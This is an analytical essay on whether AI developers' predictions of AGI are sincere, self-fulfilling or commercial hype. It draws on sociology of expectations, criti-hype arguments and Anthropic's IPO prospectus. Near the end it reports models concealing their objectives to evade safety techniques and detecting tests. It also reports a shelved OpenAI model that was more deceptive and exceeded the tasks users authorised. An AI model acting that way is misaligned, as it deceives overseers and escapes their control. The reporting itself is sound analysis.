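The challenge to the normal-technology account comes from inside the AI companies. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought self-improvement was nowhere close. But Williams cites an assessment by the research organisation METR that, by November 2026, Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate for about a year, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. This falls well short of an AI building its successor alone, and the original essay did predict a gradual increase in automation. Still, Narayanan now makes an exception explicit. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity,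 such as one that self-improvement might bring. He adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and closes with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence", a term Weston and Foerster at Meta also use.

The delay between advances in the laboratory and their wider use would distinguish his view from the abundance account. If AI came to do nearly all AI research, and within two or three years drug development, construction and law had changed beyond recognition, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about what they care about most. If those fields were still changing at the pace of earlier technologies a decade later, they would be right, however capable the models had become.

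The myth account has difficulty explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI Now cites scholars who hold that large models cannot create, and can only reflect, compress and remix existing human work. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, writes that all existing AI is "undoubtedly" domain-specific. But by late 2026 a general-purpose model could help to prove the hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and GPT-6 Astra's test results ranged from mathematics to operating a computer. A definition of remixing broad enough to include this proof would also include most human mathematics. AI Now also cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is a reason to doubt short timetables, but it doesn't show that AGI is a myth.

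None of this affects the political half of the myth account, because a technology can work and still serve as an excuse. Evidence from ordinary workplaces would distinguish between Hanna and Bender's account and Narayanan and Kapoor's. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving professionals an AI tool in realistic conditions and measuring whether their work improves. In early 2025 they found that such studies generally showed real but modest benefits. Large and lasting gains across many occupations, in trials that vendors neither paid for nor designed, would mean there was a powerful technology behind the sales pitch.

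## How developers' predictions work as promises

When the head of an AI company predicts superintelligence within a few years, investors, engineers and governments may act on the prediction, and their actions can affect whether it comes true. Sociologists have studied this effect since at least the early 1990s, mostly in other industries. The sociology of expectations treats a prediction as a present act whose consequences appear long before anyone knows whether it was accurate. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes expectations as crucial to technologies that have not reached the market, because nobody has yet shown that the product is useful and investors have to keep paying anyway. AGI fits that description, although its developers also sell other products.

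### From promise to obligation

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) argues that promising a technology helps to create the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) helped to establish this way of thinking. A promise first has to attract people who can help. *Promises, promises, promises* (Making Science Public, 2017) quotes a founding article of the field, which says expectations are important in "attracting the interest of necessary allies". For OpenAI, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) lists a $10 billion partnership with Microsoft in January 2023 and a funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, which valued the company at $300 billion and was explicitly for AGI research. Money helps a company hire,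 and officials are more likely to listen to a company that has both money and well-known researchers.

The allies then expect something in return. Van Lente (1993) argues in his doctoral thesis, *Promising technology*, that promises turn into requirements. His cases include the worldwide race for high-definition television. Once enough people accept that a technology is coming, working on it no longer feels optional. The company has spent other people's money and must show progress, its competitors must keep up, and a government without a policy looks negligent. Something like this happened in 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer then at Google, telling the New York Times that Google could not just let Bing take over from its own search and had "got to compete with that."

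In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay he posted on 23 September 2024, Altman moves from a promise to its requirements within a few lines. In passages quoted in Siegler's *An AI Call to Arms*, Altman says that putting AI into as many hands as possible will take cheap and abundant computing power, and therefore a lot of energy and chips. Without enough infrastructure, he warns, AI will be a scarce resource "that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. Readers who hope for prosperity from AI therefore have a reason to support building power stations. Siegler took this to be the real point of the essay and thought Altman had probably timed it for a United Nations debate that was about to open.

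If the money and effort produce good results, the next promise is easier to believe. A 2020 OpenAI paper on scaling laws suggested that language models improve as they get bigger. Belsunces Gonçalves, though deeply sceptical of AGI, accepts that ChatGPT's success reinforced this claim. Disappointing results have the opposite effect. Brown, writing about biotechnology, describes researchers and participants who seem to be "buffeted between cycles of hype and disappointment".

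### Expectation, vision, imaginary and hype

Altman's remark that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away is an expectation, meaning a specific claim about a future technology that other people can act on. His larger picture of an Intelligence Age of massive prosperity is what the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner calls a vanguard vision. This is a future described by the people closest to a technology, who claim the authority to say which outcomes are possible and which are desirable.

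A vanguard vision, held by a small group, becomes a sociotechnical imaginary only when many more people share it and institutions act on it. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who developed the concept, define imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". They mainly studied governments, such as South Korea's, which made nuclear power part of its plan for national development. An imaginary includes a view of how people ought to live as well as what machines will do. Amodei, for instance, discusses friendship and the meaning of work, and one of several possibilities he considers is an economy in which AI systems hand out resources to people.

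Unlike the other concepts, hype implies a judgment about accuracy. A statement is hype only if it raises expectations beyond what the evidence supports. Under Bareis's stricter definition, the promise must be both implausible and opportunistically exaggerated. Altman's "few thousand days" prediction is an expectation even if it proves wrong. Whether it is also hype depends on what he had grounds to believe in September 2024.

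### Two essays by company heads

Barkett, of Columbia University, compared Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000). Both men wrote for general readers and published on their own websites within weeks of each other. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, which means reading closely for what a writer includes and leaves out, how the wording frames the subject, and how the claims relate to the writer's position. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors with different attitudes to risk, and their leaders have very different manners. Barkett calls Altman a prophet and Amodei a scientist. Barkett reasons that if the two essays still persuade in the same way, the cause is probably at least partly the position the companies share. Barkett finds four rhetorical operations in both essays.

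One move is self-exemption, in which a writer disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei says he is often put off when AI leaders talk about their mission "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", but he goes on to suggest that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. From Altman, Barkett cites the admission that the Intelligence Age "will not be an entirely positive story", which is about risk and has little to do with prophecy. A passage that Siegler reproduces fits better. In it, Altman says the coming age is too bright for any present-day writer to describe properly, but soon forecasts a repaired climate, a space colony and "the discovery of all of physics".

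Barkett uses "teleological naturalization" for the practice of describing AGI as where history was already going, which hides the decisions of particular companies and investors. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and adds that the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". Amodei writes of democracy and the rule of law that "this is where humanity was already headed", and that AI could get people there faster. Barkett emphasizes Altman's three-word history of the field, "deep learning worked", in which nobody funds or chooses anything. But Altman immediately expands this to fifteen words that do include a decision, "we dedicated increasing resources to it".

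Amodei uses more than narrative to make AI seem inevitable. He writes that its basic development "seems inevitable" and is "driven by powerful market forces", a causal claim that anyone can dispute. He is much less sure about politics, and considers the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Barkett reads Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" as a declaration that democracy will win for good, but Amodei offers it as an optimistic outcome of a difficult strategy.

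A concession can also make a forecast more persuasive without changing it, which Barkett calls qualified acknowledgment. Altman accepts that AI may disrupt labour markets, but within two paragraphs he dismisses the worry, writing "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do" and pointing out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei's concessions are harder to dismiss. Under a good test that Barkett suggests, a hedge is real if it narrows the claims that follow it or leaves room for alternatives. Amodei's list of limits on intelligence mostly passes. He uses it to reject the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in days, and to explain why he is less confident about ending poverty than about inventing cures. Even for health, he guesses that only about half of the benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years.

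The last operation is implicit indispensability. Neither writer discusses competitors, revenue or obligations to investors. Barkett argues that readers are therefore shown a future that seems to depend on these companies, but never see the companies as businesses. Both writers use "we" sometimes for humanity and sometimes, apparently, for the people building AI. Amodei ends with "We have the opportunity to play some small role in making it real." Both also present the world's poor and sick as major beneficiaries, which makes anyone who wants to slow down seem to be prolonging other people's suffering.

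This finding is the weakest of the four, at least for Amodei. He calls it dangerous to view companies as "unilaterally shaping the world", and he wants democratic governments to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. But his essay also gives some support to Barkett's broader complaint that such visions leave no room for other futures. Amodei worries about an "opt-out problem", in which people decline the benefits of AI, and compares them to the anti-vaccine movement. He rules out coercion and hopes to improve their understanding of science. He doesn't consider that some of them might understand the science and still have good reasons to refuse.

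Barkett is also careless with a few details, which matters in a study of wording. Barkett says Anthropic's name appears twice in Amodei's essay, but it appears at least four times. Barkett also changes Amodei's phrase "essentially religious terms" to "quasi-religious". Neither mistake overturns the analysis.

The choice of texts is a bigger problem. Both essays are about the benefits of AI, so they naturally give the risks less weight. Amodei later wrote a follow-up, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which according to Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* deals with the dangers and the need to minimise them. A comparison that included it would probably find the two men further apart. Altman has kept more closely to the pattern. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025) excerpts his follow-up of June 2025, in which he describes "humanity", rather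 than any particular company, as close to building superintelligence.

A close reading cannot establish that anybody was persuaded, and Barkett describes the study as an account of production only. It shows two influential people offering a vision in a form that suits wide adoption. Researchers would have to study readers, voters and officials to find out whether the vision has become an imaginary in Jasanoff and Kim's sense.

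### How the promise spreads and why it lasts

Bareis studied how excitement about chatbots spread beyond the companies that started it, using the websites of six popular chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent figures, and 86 New York Times articles published between November 2022 and August 2024. OpenAI greeted users with the words "Ask me anything", which presented a text-predicting program as a source of knowledge. Journalists then reported on the strange behavior of similar programs, most famously when Bing's chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose to leave his wife. They also covered the rivalry between technology companies as an arms race. In 2023, researchers and executives asked for a pause of at least six months in one open letter and compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war in another.

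Bareis also considers the audience, which Barkett leaves out, and found that the language of battle came more from the newspaper than from the company heads. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told the newspaper that he sometimes got concerned when people used the word "race". Others can therefore turn a promise into something that the person who made it did not say and may not want.

Warnings can spread in the same way. Alvial-Palavicino (2015), in *The Future as Practice*, observes that an uncertain future seems urgent whether people present it as an opportunity or a threat. The letters of 2023 described AI as extremely powerful, which is also what its sellers wanted readers to believe. Bareis notes that the letters attracted enormous attention and that none of the companies paused.

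Bareis is less convincing on motive. Bareis uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit to argue that people who drive hype are not so much lying as indifferent to whether their claims are true. Websites and newspaper interviews are poor evidence of such indifference. The 17 figures include Hinton and Bengio, who warn of catastrophe and may mean what they say. Bareis also recommends denying hypers a platform, since even criticism gives them the attention they want. That might work against empty claims, but it would also stop people from finding out which claims are empty. In the study, Bareis treats logic as something language models were never designed for, yet models have since become very good at proving theorems.

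Ordinary hype tends to collapse when a product disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves coined "deep hype" to explain why excitement about AGI has lasted much longer. Deep hype consists of promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which hardly anyone can check now. It relies on nine kinds of uncertainty. Four are about AGI itself: what it is, what it will be used for, when it will come and what it will be worth. The other five are about its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

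A promise lasts longer when it is vague. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts technologies that have many possible uses with a narrowly defined one such as insulin. If insulin had failed to treat diabetes, its promoters could not have claimed it was really for something else. AGI's promoters have more flexibility, because they can describe it as near enough to justify investment and light regulation today but too distant for anyone to have to deliver it this year.

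The way the goal has moved is some evidence for this account. In 2024 Siegler was already joking that superintelligence was "the artist formerly known as 'AGI'", and a few months later Altman wrote that OpenAI was turning its attention from AGI to superintelligence. But Belsunces Gonçalves also calls AGI a fiction because it is not technically feasible, and describes it as always just beyond reach. Yet in 2026 Huang and Brockman said that it had arrived. Their evidence was thin, but someone whose business depended on AGI staying out of reach would have little reason to announce its arrival.

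Some of the predictions also have dates. Belsunces Gonçalves cites Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Many people found that forecast eccentric at the time, but after GPT-6 Astra it looks rather good. A sceptic could still argue that Astra falls short of AGI, though to argue this fairly they would have to specify what would fulfil the promise. Otherwise the theory of deep hype is as hard to refute as the promises it criticises.

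### Signalling to investors and regulators

A simpler explanation for the essays of 2024 is that they were written for people with money and power. AI companies need enormous investment and depend on government policy. A company is worth more if AGI seems certain, and regulators may treat it more gently if its purpose is to cure disease. Siegler wondered why Altman had published when he did, and most of the possible answers fit this explanation: OpenAI was raising more than $6 billion, it had just launched its o1 model, and the United Nations was about to meet.

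Barkett accepts this reading but considers it incomplete, because it takes the companies' interests as given. In Barkett's view, a chief executive who writes about the fate of civilisation is helping to create a new role, the authorised steward of humanity's future. The company's interests then come to look like the steward's interests. If the essays are only publicity, disclosure rules might be enough. But if they help to create authority, Barkett argues, the public needs forums where the companies must argue openly as businesses and where participants treat the course of AI development as a series of choices.

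This reply does not rule out signalling as the cause, because someone can write an essay to reassure investors and become a public sage as a result. Barkett's main evidence is the similarity between the essays, but two companies that want money from the same investors and goodwill from the same governments would probably write similar essays too. Barkett concedes that companies in a new market may have good strategic reasons to converge, and answers that this convergence goes deeper than style. But the shared position that Barkett uses to explain the convergence includes shared incentives, so the depth of the similarity does not show which explanation is right.

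Comparisons might show whether financial incentives explain developers' predictions about AGI. Barkett proposes looking at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, though these companies have investors too. A better test would use people with nothing to sell, or the private letters of people who have something to sell. Some evidence of this sort already exists. Goertzel and Legg were promoting AGI in the early 2000s, when it brought them more ridicule than money, so the belief can exist without the incentive. But their example does little to explain why Altman wrote what he did in 2024. Barkett calls the absence of a comparable company without this rhetoric "itself informative", but it mainly means that nobody has been able to test this explanation.

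### Whether a prediction can be sincere, correct and self-fulfilling

A sincere and correct prediction can help make itself true. For example, a depositor might believe that her bank is going to fail, tell her neighbours and withdraw her savings. If the neighbours do the same, the bank may fail partly because of their withdrawals.

Predictions of AGI could also help to make themselves true. If models get "predictably better with scale", as Altman wrote of deep learning, and the promise of superintelligence attracts the money for that scale, then making the promise helps to keep it. Chip manufacturers spent decades using Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, as a planning target, which helped to keep it accurate. But while enough frightened depositors can ruin even a sound bank, investors' hopes can't make an unworkable method work.

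Calling AGI inevitable means that it would come whatever people decided, which is a stronger claim than that it will come. Suppose the chance of AGI by some date is 80% if people believe in it and fund it, and 30% if they don't. A forecast of 80% is then right, provided that people do believe in it and fund it, but the claim that AGI is inevitable is wrong. If the two figures were 97% and 95%, AGI would be close to inevitable and the promise would hardly matter. Since AGI might well arrive on time in both cases, its arrival would not show that it had been inevitable.

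Competing models are only months behind the best ones, which suggests that if one developer stopped, the others would soon take its place. But all these developers are responding to much the same promise, so the small lead does not show what would happen if they all lost their funding or if several governments stopped them at once.

Amodei's own claim is about the first situation. He writes that market forces drive AI development but that people's actions can greatly change the risks, and he gives this as a reason for Anthropic to focus on risk. This is sensible for one company, which can make its own models safer even if it cannot stop the market. Governments are in a different position because they write many of the rules that markets follow. Amodei himself observes that the technologies people have managed to hold back, such as nuclear power, tend to be subject to collective political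 decisions.

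## Whether commercial interest discredits the claims

Many of the people who say that AGI is near own part of a company that is trying to build it. Critics often treat this as a reason to ignore them. Spelled out, the argument from interest runs as follows:

1. Developers gain when other people believe that AGI is near.
2. People who gain from a belief are unreliable witnesses to it.
3. No independent evidence supports this belief.
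4. Other people should therefore disregard it.

The argument from commercial interest fails without the claim that independent evidence is lacking, which critics tend to leave out. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, but doctors still have reason to prescribe the drug if university trials also show that it works.

O'Sullivan comes close to making the whole argument in his essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025). He writes that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are "those building the very systems they warn against", that their story has little to do with any scientific consensus, and that the real question is who benefits when people believe it.

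### What developers gain

In November 2026 Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It raised $81.3 billion, passing the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The founders sold $1.75 billion of shares, Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO*. Staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, so ordinary researchers who talk about superintelligence may also have a financial stake.

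Part of Anthropic's IPO price reflects its growth rather than AGI. *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (Straits Times, 2026) gives a target valuation of $1.4 trillion and revenue running at $81 billion a year. Investors might pay that multiple, about 17 times revenue, for any company growing this fast. But Anthropic's plans also depend on something close to the claim that AGI is near. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document Anthropic wrote for investors, finds that the core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anyone who thought self-improvement was decades away would have good reason to pay less.

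Believing that AGI is near can also make people want to regulate or even nationalise the companies building it. On balance, though, developers clearly gain when investors believe their claims.

### Warnings as advertising

The benefit to a company is less obvious when its staff say its product might kill everyone. Lee Vinsel, a technology scholar at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour applies the term to AI companies in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). The reasoning is that only an extremely powerful technology could end the human race, and investors will pay a great deal for such a technology. Serazio (2026) jokes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants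 You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that predictions of disaster generate press and impress potential investors, and that the environmental damage the companies do is the greater threat.

These articles followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to ‘AI killing us all’* quotes two colleagues who backed him. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims its developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people widely took his post for either a communications gaffe or calculated fear marketing before the IPO. A post that can be read either way is, on its own, poor evidence of a marketing plan.

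Some of these critics do not allege a deliberate strategy. Seymour, in Jacobin, does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, suspects that Silicon Valley has come to believe its own myth. This makes the charge more plausible but less damaging. If the warnings are sincere and merely happen to attract investors, their appeal to investors is not evidence for or against them. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, conclude that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone.

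It is unclear whether the warnings sell anything. Companies that build nuclear reactors do not usually advertise the chance of a meltdown. A defender of the criti-hype theory can answer that a meltdown doesn't make a reactor produce more electricity, whereas the same abilities could make an AI both dangerous and useful. That is a good answer about investors but a weaker one about customers. Serazio himself describes AI as deeply unpopular, and the more than seventy television commercials for AI that he studied had themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, so AI companies apparently prefer to advertise by showing people getting things done.

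In O'Sullivan's political version of the theory, the warnings don't have to sell anything. By warning of catastrophe, developers present themselves as reluctant guardians who alone can prevent it, and who therefore need capital, secrecy and freedom from ordinary oversight. Critics also suspect that large companies want safety rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. O'Sullivan's main example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour, many employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them all. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes: "It was never about saving humanity; it was about profit."

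The episode shows that a board with formal power could not hold out against the company's staff and its biggest investor. It is much weaker evidence of what the employees believed, because someone who sincerely thought that OpenAI was about to build AGI, and that Altman was the best person to lead it, would have threatened to leave too.

### What an interested witness is worth

A claim can be evidence even when the person making it has a commercial interest in it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular company will build AGI within five years, and the company's chief executive then announces that it will. Because the announcement helps to raise money, the executive would be 90% likely to make it if it were true and 60% likely if it were false. The announcement should then raise the listener's estimate from 30% to about 39%.

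In 1,000 situations like this one, the claim would be true in 300 and false in 700. The executive would make the announcement in 270 of the true cases and 420 of the false ones. So 270 of the 690 announcements would be true, and the listener should raise their estimate from 30% to about 39%.

Now suppose the speaker is an outside researcher with nothing to sell, who would also make the claim with a probability of 0.9 if it were true, but with a probability of only 0.2 if it were false. This researcher would make the claim in 270 of the true cases and 140 of the false ones, so it would be true in 270 of those 410 cases, or about 66%. The two speakers differ only in how often they would say AGI was coming if it wasn't.

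If the executive would make the announcement with a probability of 0.9 whether or not it was true, the listener should ignore it and stay at 30%. At most, then, a commercial interest removes the announcement as a reason to believe the claim. People who go from "he would say that" to "so it isn't happening" need separate evidence that the claim is false.

It also matters when an interested speaker holds back. On the same figures, the first executive would stay silent in only 30 of the true cases but in 280 of the false ones, so silence should lower the listener's estimate from 30% to about 10%. An admission against the speaker's interest deserves similar attention. When Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent", he was playing down the technology that his chips make possible, although as head of Nvidia he also has some reason to think the company irreplaceable.

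Listeners can also go wrong by treating announcements that share an incentive as independent evidence. If ten executives like the first one made the announcement, and a listener counted each as a separate witness, the listener's estimate would rise from 30% to 96%. But ten people who want money from the same investors and read one another's posts provide far weaker evidence than ten independent witnesses.

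All this depends on the figure of 0.6, and nobody knows the real figure. The speaker's record of past forecasts would help to estimate it. It would also help to know whether the speaker expected AGI soon before having a financial stake, since people who already expect it are more likely to take a job at Anthropic or OpenAI and then acquire shares. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher quoted by TechCentral.ie, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Senior employees probably own more shares, which could explain this, but so could knowing more about unreleased models or having joined early because they were already worried.

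### Evidence that does not depend on the developers

There is independent evidence for developers' claims about what AI can already do. Mathematicians outside Anthropic can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and whether it is correct doesn't depend on who profits from it. Outside organisations also measure how long a task AI can complete. By 2026, dismissing reports of rapid progress because they came from AI companies meant ignoring a good deal of evidence from other sources.

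This evidence does not establish that superintelligence will arrive within a few years. Anyone who draws that conclusion from present abilities must assume that progress will continue or speed up and that no obstacle will stop it. But readers can examine that assumption, and they can judge Amodei's reasoning about exponential improvement without trusting him.

The argument from commercial interest is strongest against claims that only insiders can check. When Amodei wrote that AI was already speeding up the development of its successors at Anthropic, outsiders largely had to take his word for it. Such a claim deserves strong skepticism until the company lets outsiders examine the evidence.

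### The Anthropic prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, which describes the company and its risks to potential investors. The prospectus is part of Form S-1, a filing with the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages on risk out of roughly 300, including a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk discussion was long by industry standards. In a September draft, risks took up roughly 80 of 261 pages, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

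Anthropic repeated the warnings in a document where lying is illegal, and people who take the warnings seriously can cite this in their favor. Those who regard them as marketing can point out that the document's purpose is to sell shares. Both points are correct, but US securities law makes each weaker than it looks.

Under SEC rules, a company must discuss the material factors that make its shares a speculative or risky investment. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If the filing misstates a material fact, or leaves out one needed to keep it from being misleading, investors can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They have little reason to sue over a warning that turns out to be unnecessary. Company lawyers therefore tend to include every danger they can think of.

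By the time Anthropic filed, Hubinger had publicly put the chance of human extinction at more than 10%. A lawyer would have been reckless to leave that risk out of the filing, whatever Anthropic's executives thought. Suppose the warning had a 95% chance of appearing if the executives believed in the danger and a 90% chance if they didn't. A reader who had thought it 30% likely that they believed in it should then raise this to only 31%. The SEC hasn't vouched for the contents either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the document's "accuracy or adequacy".

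The wording of the warning is cautious too. In the sentence quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic says only that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that, without appropriate safeguards, sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. That statement is true even if the concerns are mistaken. The 94 pages also cover ordinary business worries, the company's dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation, so the page count makes the filing sound more apocalyptic than it is.

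Nolan calls the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to go public. Mowshowitz thinks they understate the danger. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as routine engineering, and tries to sound like a normal company. If he is right, this counts against the criti-hype theory, because Anthropic toned down its warnings when it had the most to gain from impressing investors. Supporters of the theory could reply that lawyers tone down all such disclosures, and that newspapers had already given the more dramatic warnings free publicity.

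Other passages are better evidence than the sentence about extinction, because they describe specific weaknesses that would embarrass any company. Anthropic says that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research. It says that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". It also admits that models may detect when they are being tested, which limits what the tests can show. Each statement would expose Anthropic to lawsuits if it were materially false. These passages are good evidence that Anthropic finds its models hard to evaluate, though they do not show when AGI will arrive.

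The same document is also heavily promotional. ABC News quotes Anthropic's belief that abundant AI will transform every sector of the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did. Prospectuses often combine ambitious hopes with long lists of risks, though seldom on this scale.

Demand for the shares was heavy. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they made this gain on their first day of trading, while US share indexes stood at seven-month lows. Trading is better evidence of demand than the number of orders. Sources told The Straits Times that investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available, but Kedrosky (2026), in *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription Myth*, considers such figures almost meaningless. Banks choose the size of the offering and help to set the price, then leak the number of orders.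 Investors ask for more than they want because they expect to receive only a fraction, and the orders do not bind them, so Kedrosky was once able to bid for the whole of Facebook's IPO.

So investors wanted the shares, but not necessarily because of the warnings. They may have been buying fast-growing revenue and ignoring the warnings. Nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without the talk of extinction, and SpaceX had raised almost as much five months earlier with less than half as many pages on risk. The price also doesn't show that investors disbelieved the warnings. If AI kills everyone, all other investments become worthless too, so a selfish investor only needs to consider how the shares will do if people survive. Even an investor who takes a 10% chance of extinction seriously therefore has no special reason to avoid Anthropic's shares.

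### Acts that cost money

Companies can easily say things they don't mean, so a better test of sincerity is whether they give anything up. Umoh argues in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that executives who warn of danger must eventually change how their companies act. Such a change is evidence of sincerity to the extent that an insincere company would not have made it.

Evidence from the first months after Coxon's resignation points both ways. In September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Ten days later, according to The Straits Times, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. Anthropic had also disclosed that safety work received about 6% of its computing power for AI research during one sampled week in July. That seems low for a company where some staff fear human extinction, although some safety research may need researchers more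 than computing power.

OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. The decision shows that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a product, but it is only modest evidence about what its executives believe. OpenAI gave up some sales and gave its competitors an opening, but a company interested only in profit could well have made the same choice. Customers do not want a deceptive assistant that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI might have had to pay for the damage. It also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it released GPT-6.2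 Astra in November.

Anthropic's training delay is harder to explain as quality control, because the model did not exist yet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. He said that the purpose was to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The training delay went further than Mowshowitz had expected a month earlier, when he concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

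The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), modelled the six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of its length. Most of the delay could disappear because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors keep working.

The estimate measures how much safer the delay made the world, so it doesn't show that the delay was an empty gesture, though critics could read it that way. Sincerity depends on what the delay cost Anthropic, just as a person might sincerely give up a month's salary to a charity that achieves almost nothing. That cost is uncertain. At $81 billion a year, Anthropic's revenue comes to roughly $9 billion in six weeks, but existing models stayed on sale and the company could use its computers for other work, so the delay may have cost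 far less. Amodei's announcement was also less impressive than it would have been before the IPO, because he made it eleven days after the shares began trading, when Anthropic already had the investors' money.

Anthropic also told investors, according to The Straits Times, that it believes the market will reward reliable and secure AI, though it admitted that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. If safety does pay off, spending on it is partly an ordinary investment, which makes it harder to tell whether a company is acting from conscience or commercial foresight. Anthropic made a clearer sacrifice when it refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan recounts that the president then told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. This is good evidence that Anthropic will lose business over a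 principle, but the principle was about how people use AI and had little to do with how soon AGI will come.

Anthropic's legal form makes such sacrifices easier to defend. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic says in the filing that a trust whose members are supposed to have no financial stake elects most of the board, while the founders together control 50.1% of the votes on other matters. The directors can therefore give up profit for safety, but this arrangement does not guarantee that they will.

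### Warnings from people without a stake

Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". Giving up a senior job to issue a warning is a personal sacrifice, and the criti-hype theory does not easily explain why a man no longer at Google would want to advertise its products. Coxon also left his job, although departing employees often keep shares they have already earned.

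Ball nevertheless calls the extinction story "imposed by the AI industry itself", and regrets that reporters have hardly examined its origins. The story's history only partly supports him. O'Sullivan traces it to the mathematicians John von Neumann and Irving John Good, who were discussing self-improving machines by the 1960s, and then to Yudkowsky's circle and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. OpenAI was founded the following year, and Seymour points out in Jacobin that its founders started it partly out of fear of AI. The industry later amplified the story and profited from it, but the story was at first more a cause of the companies than a product of them.

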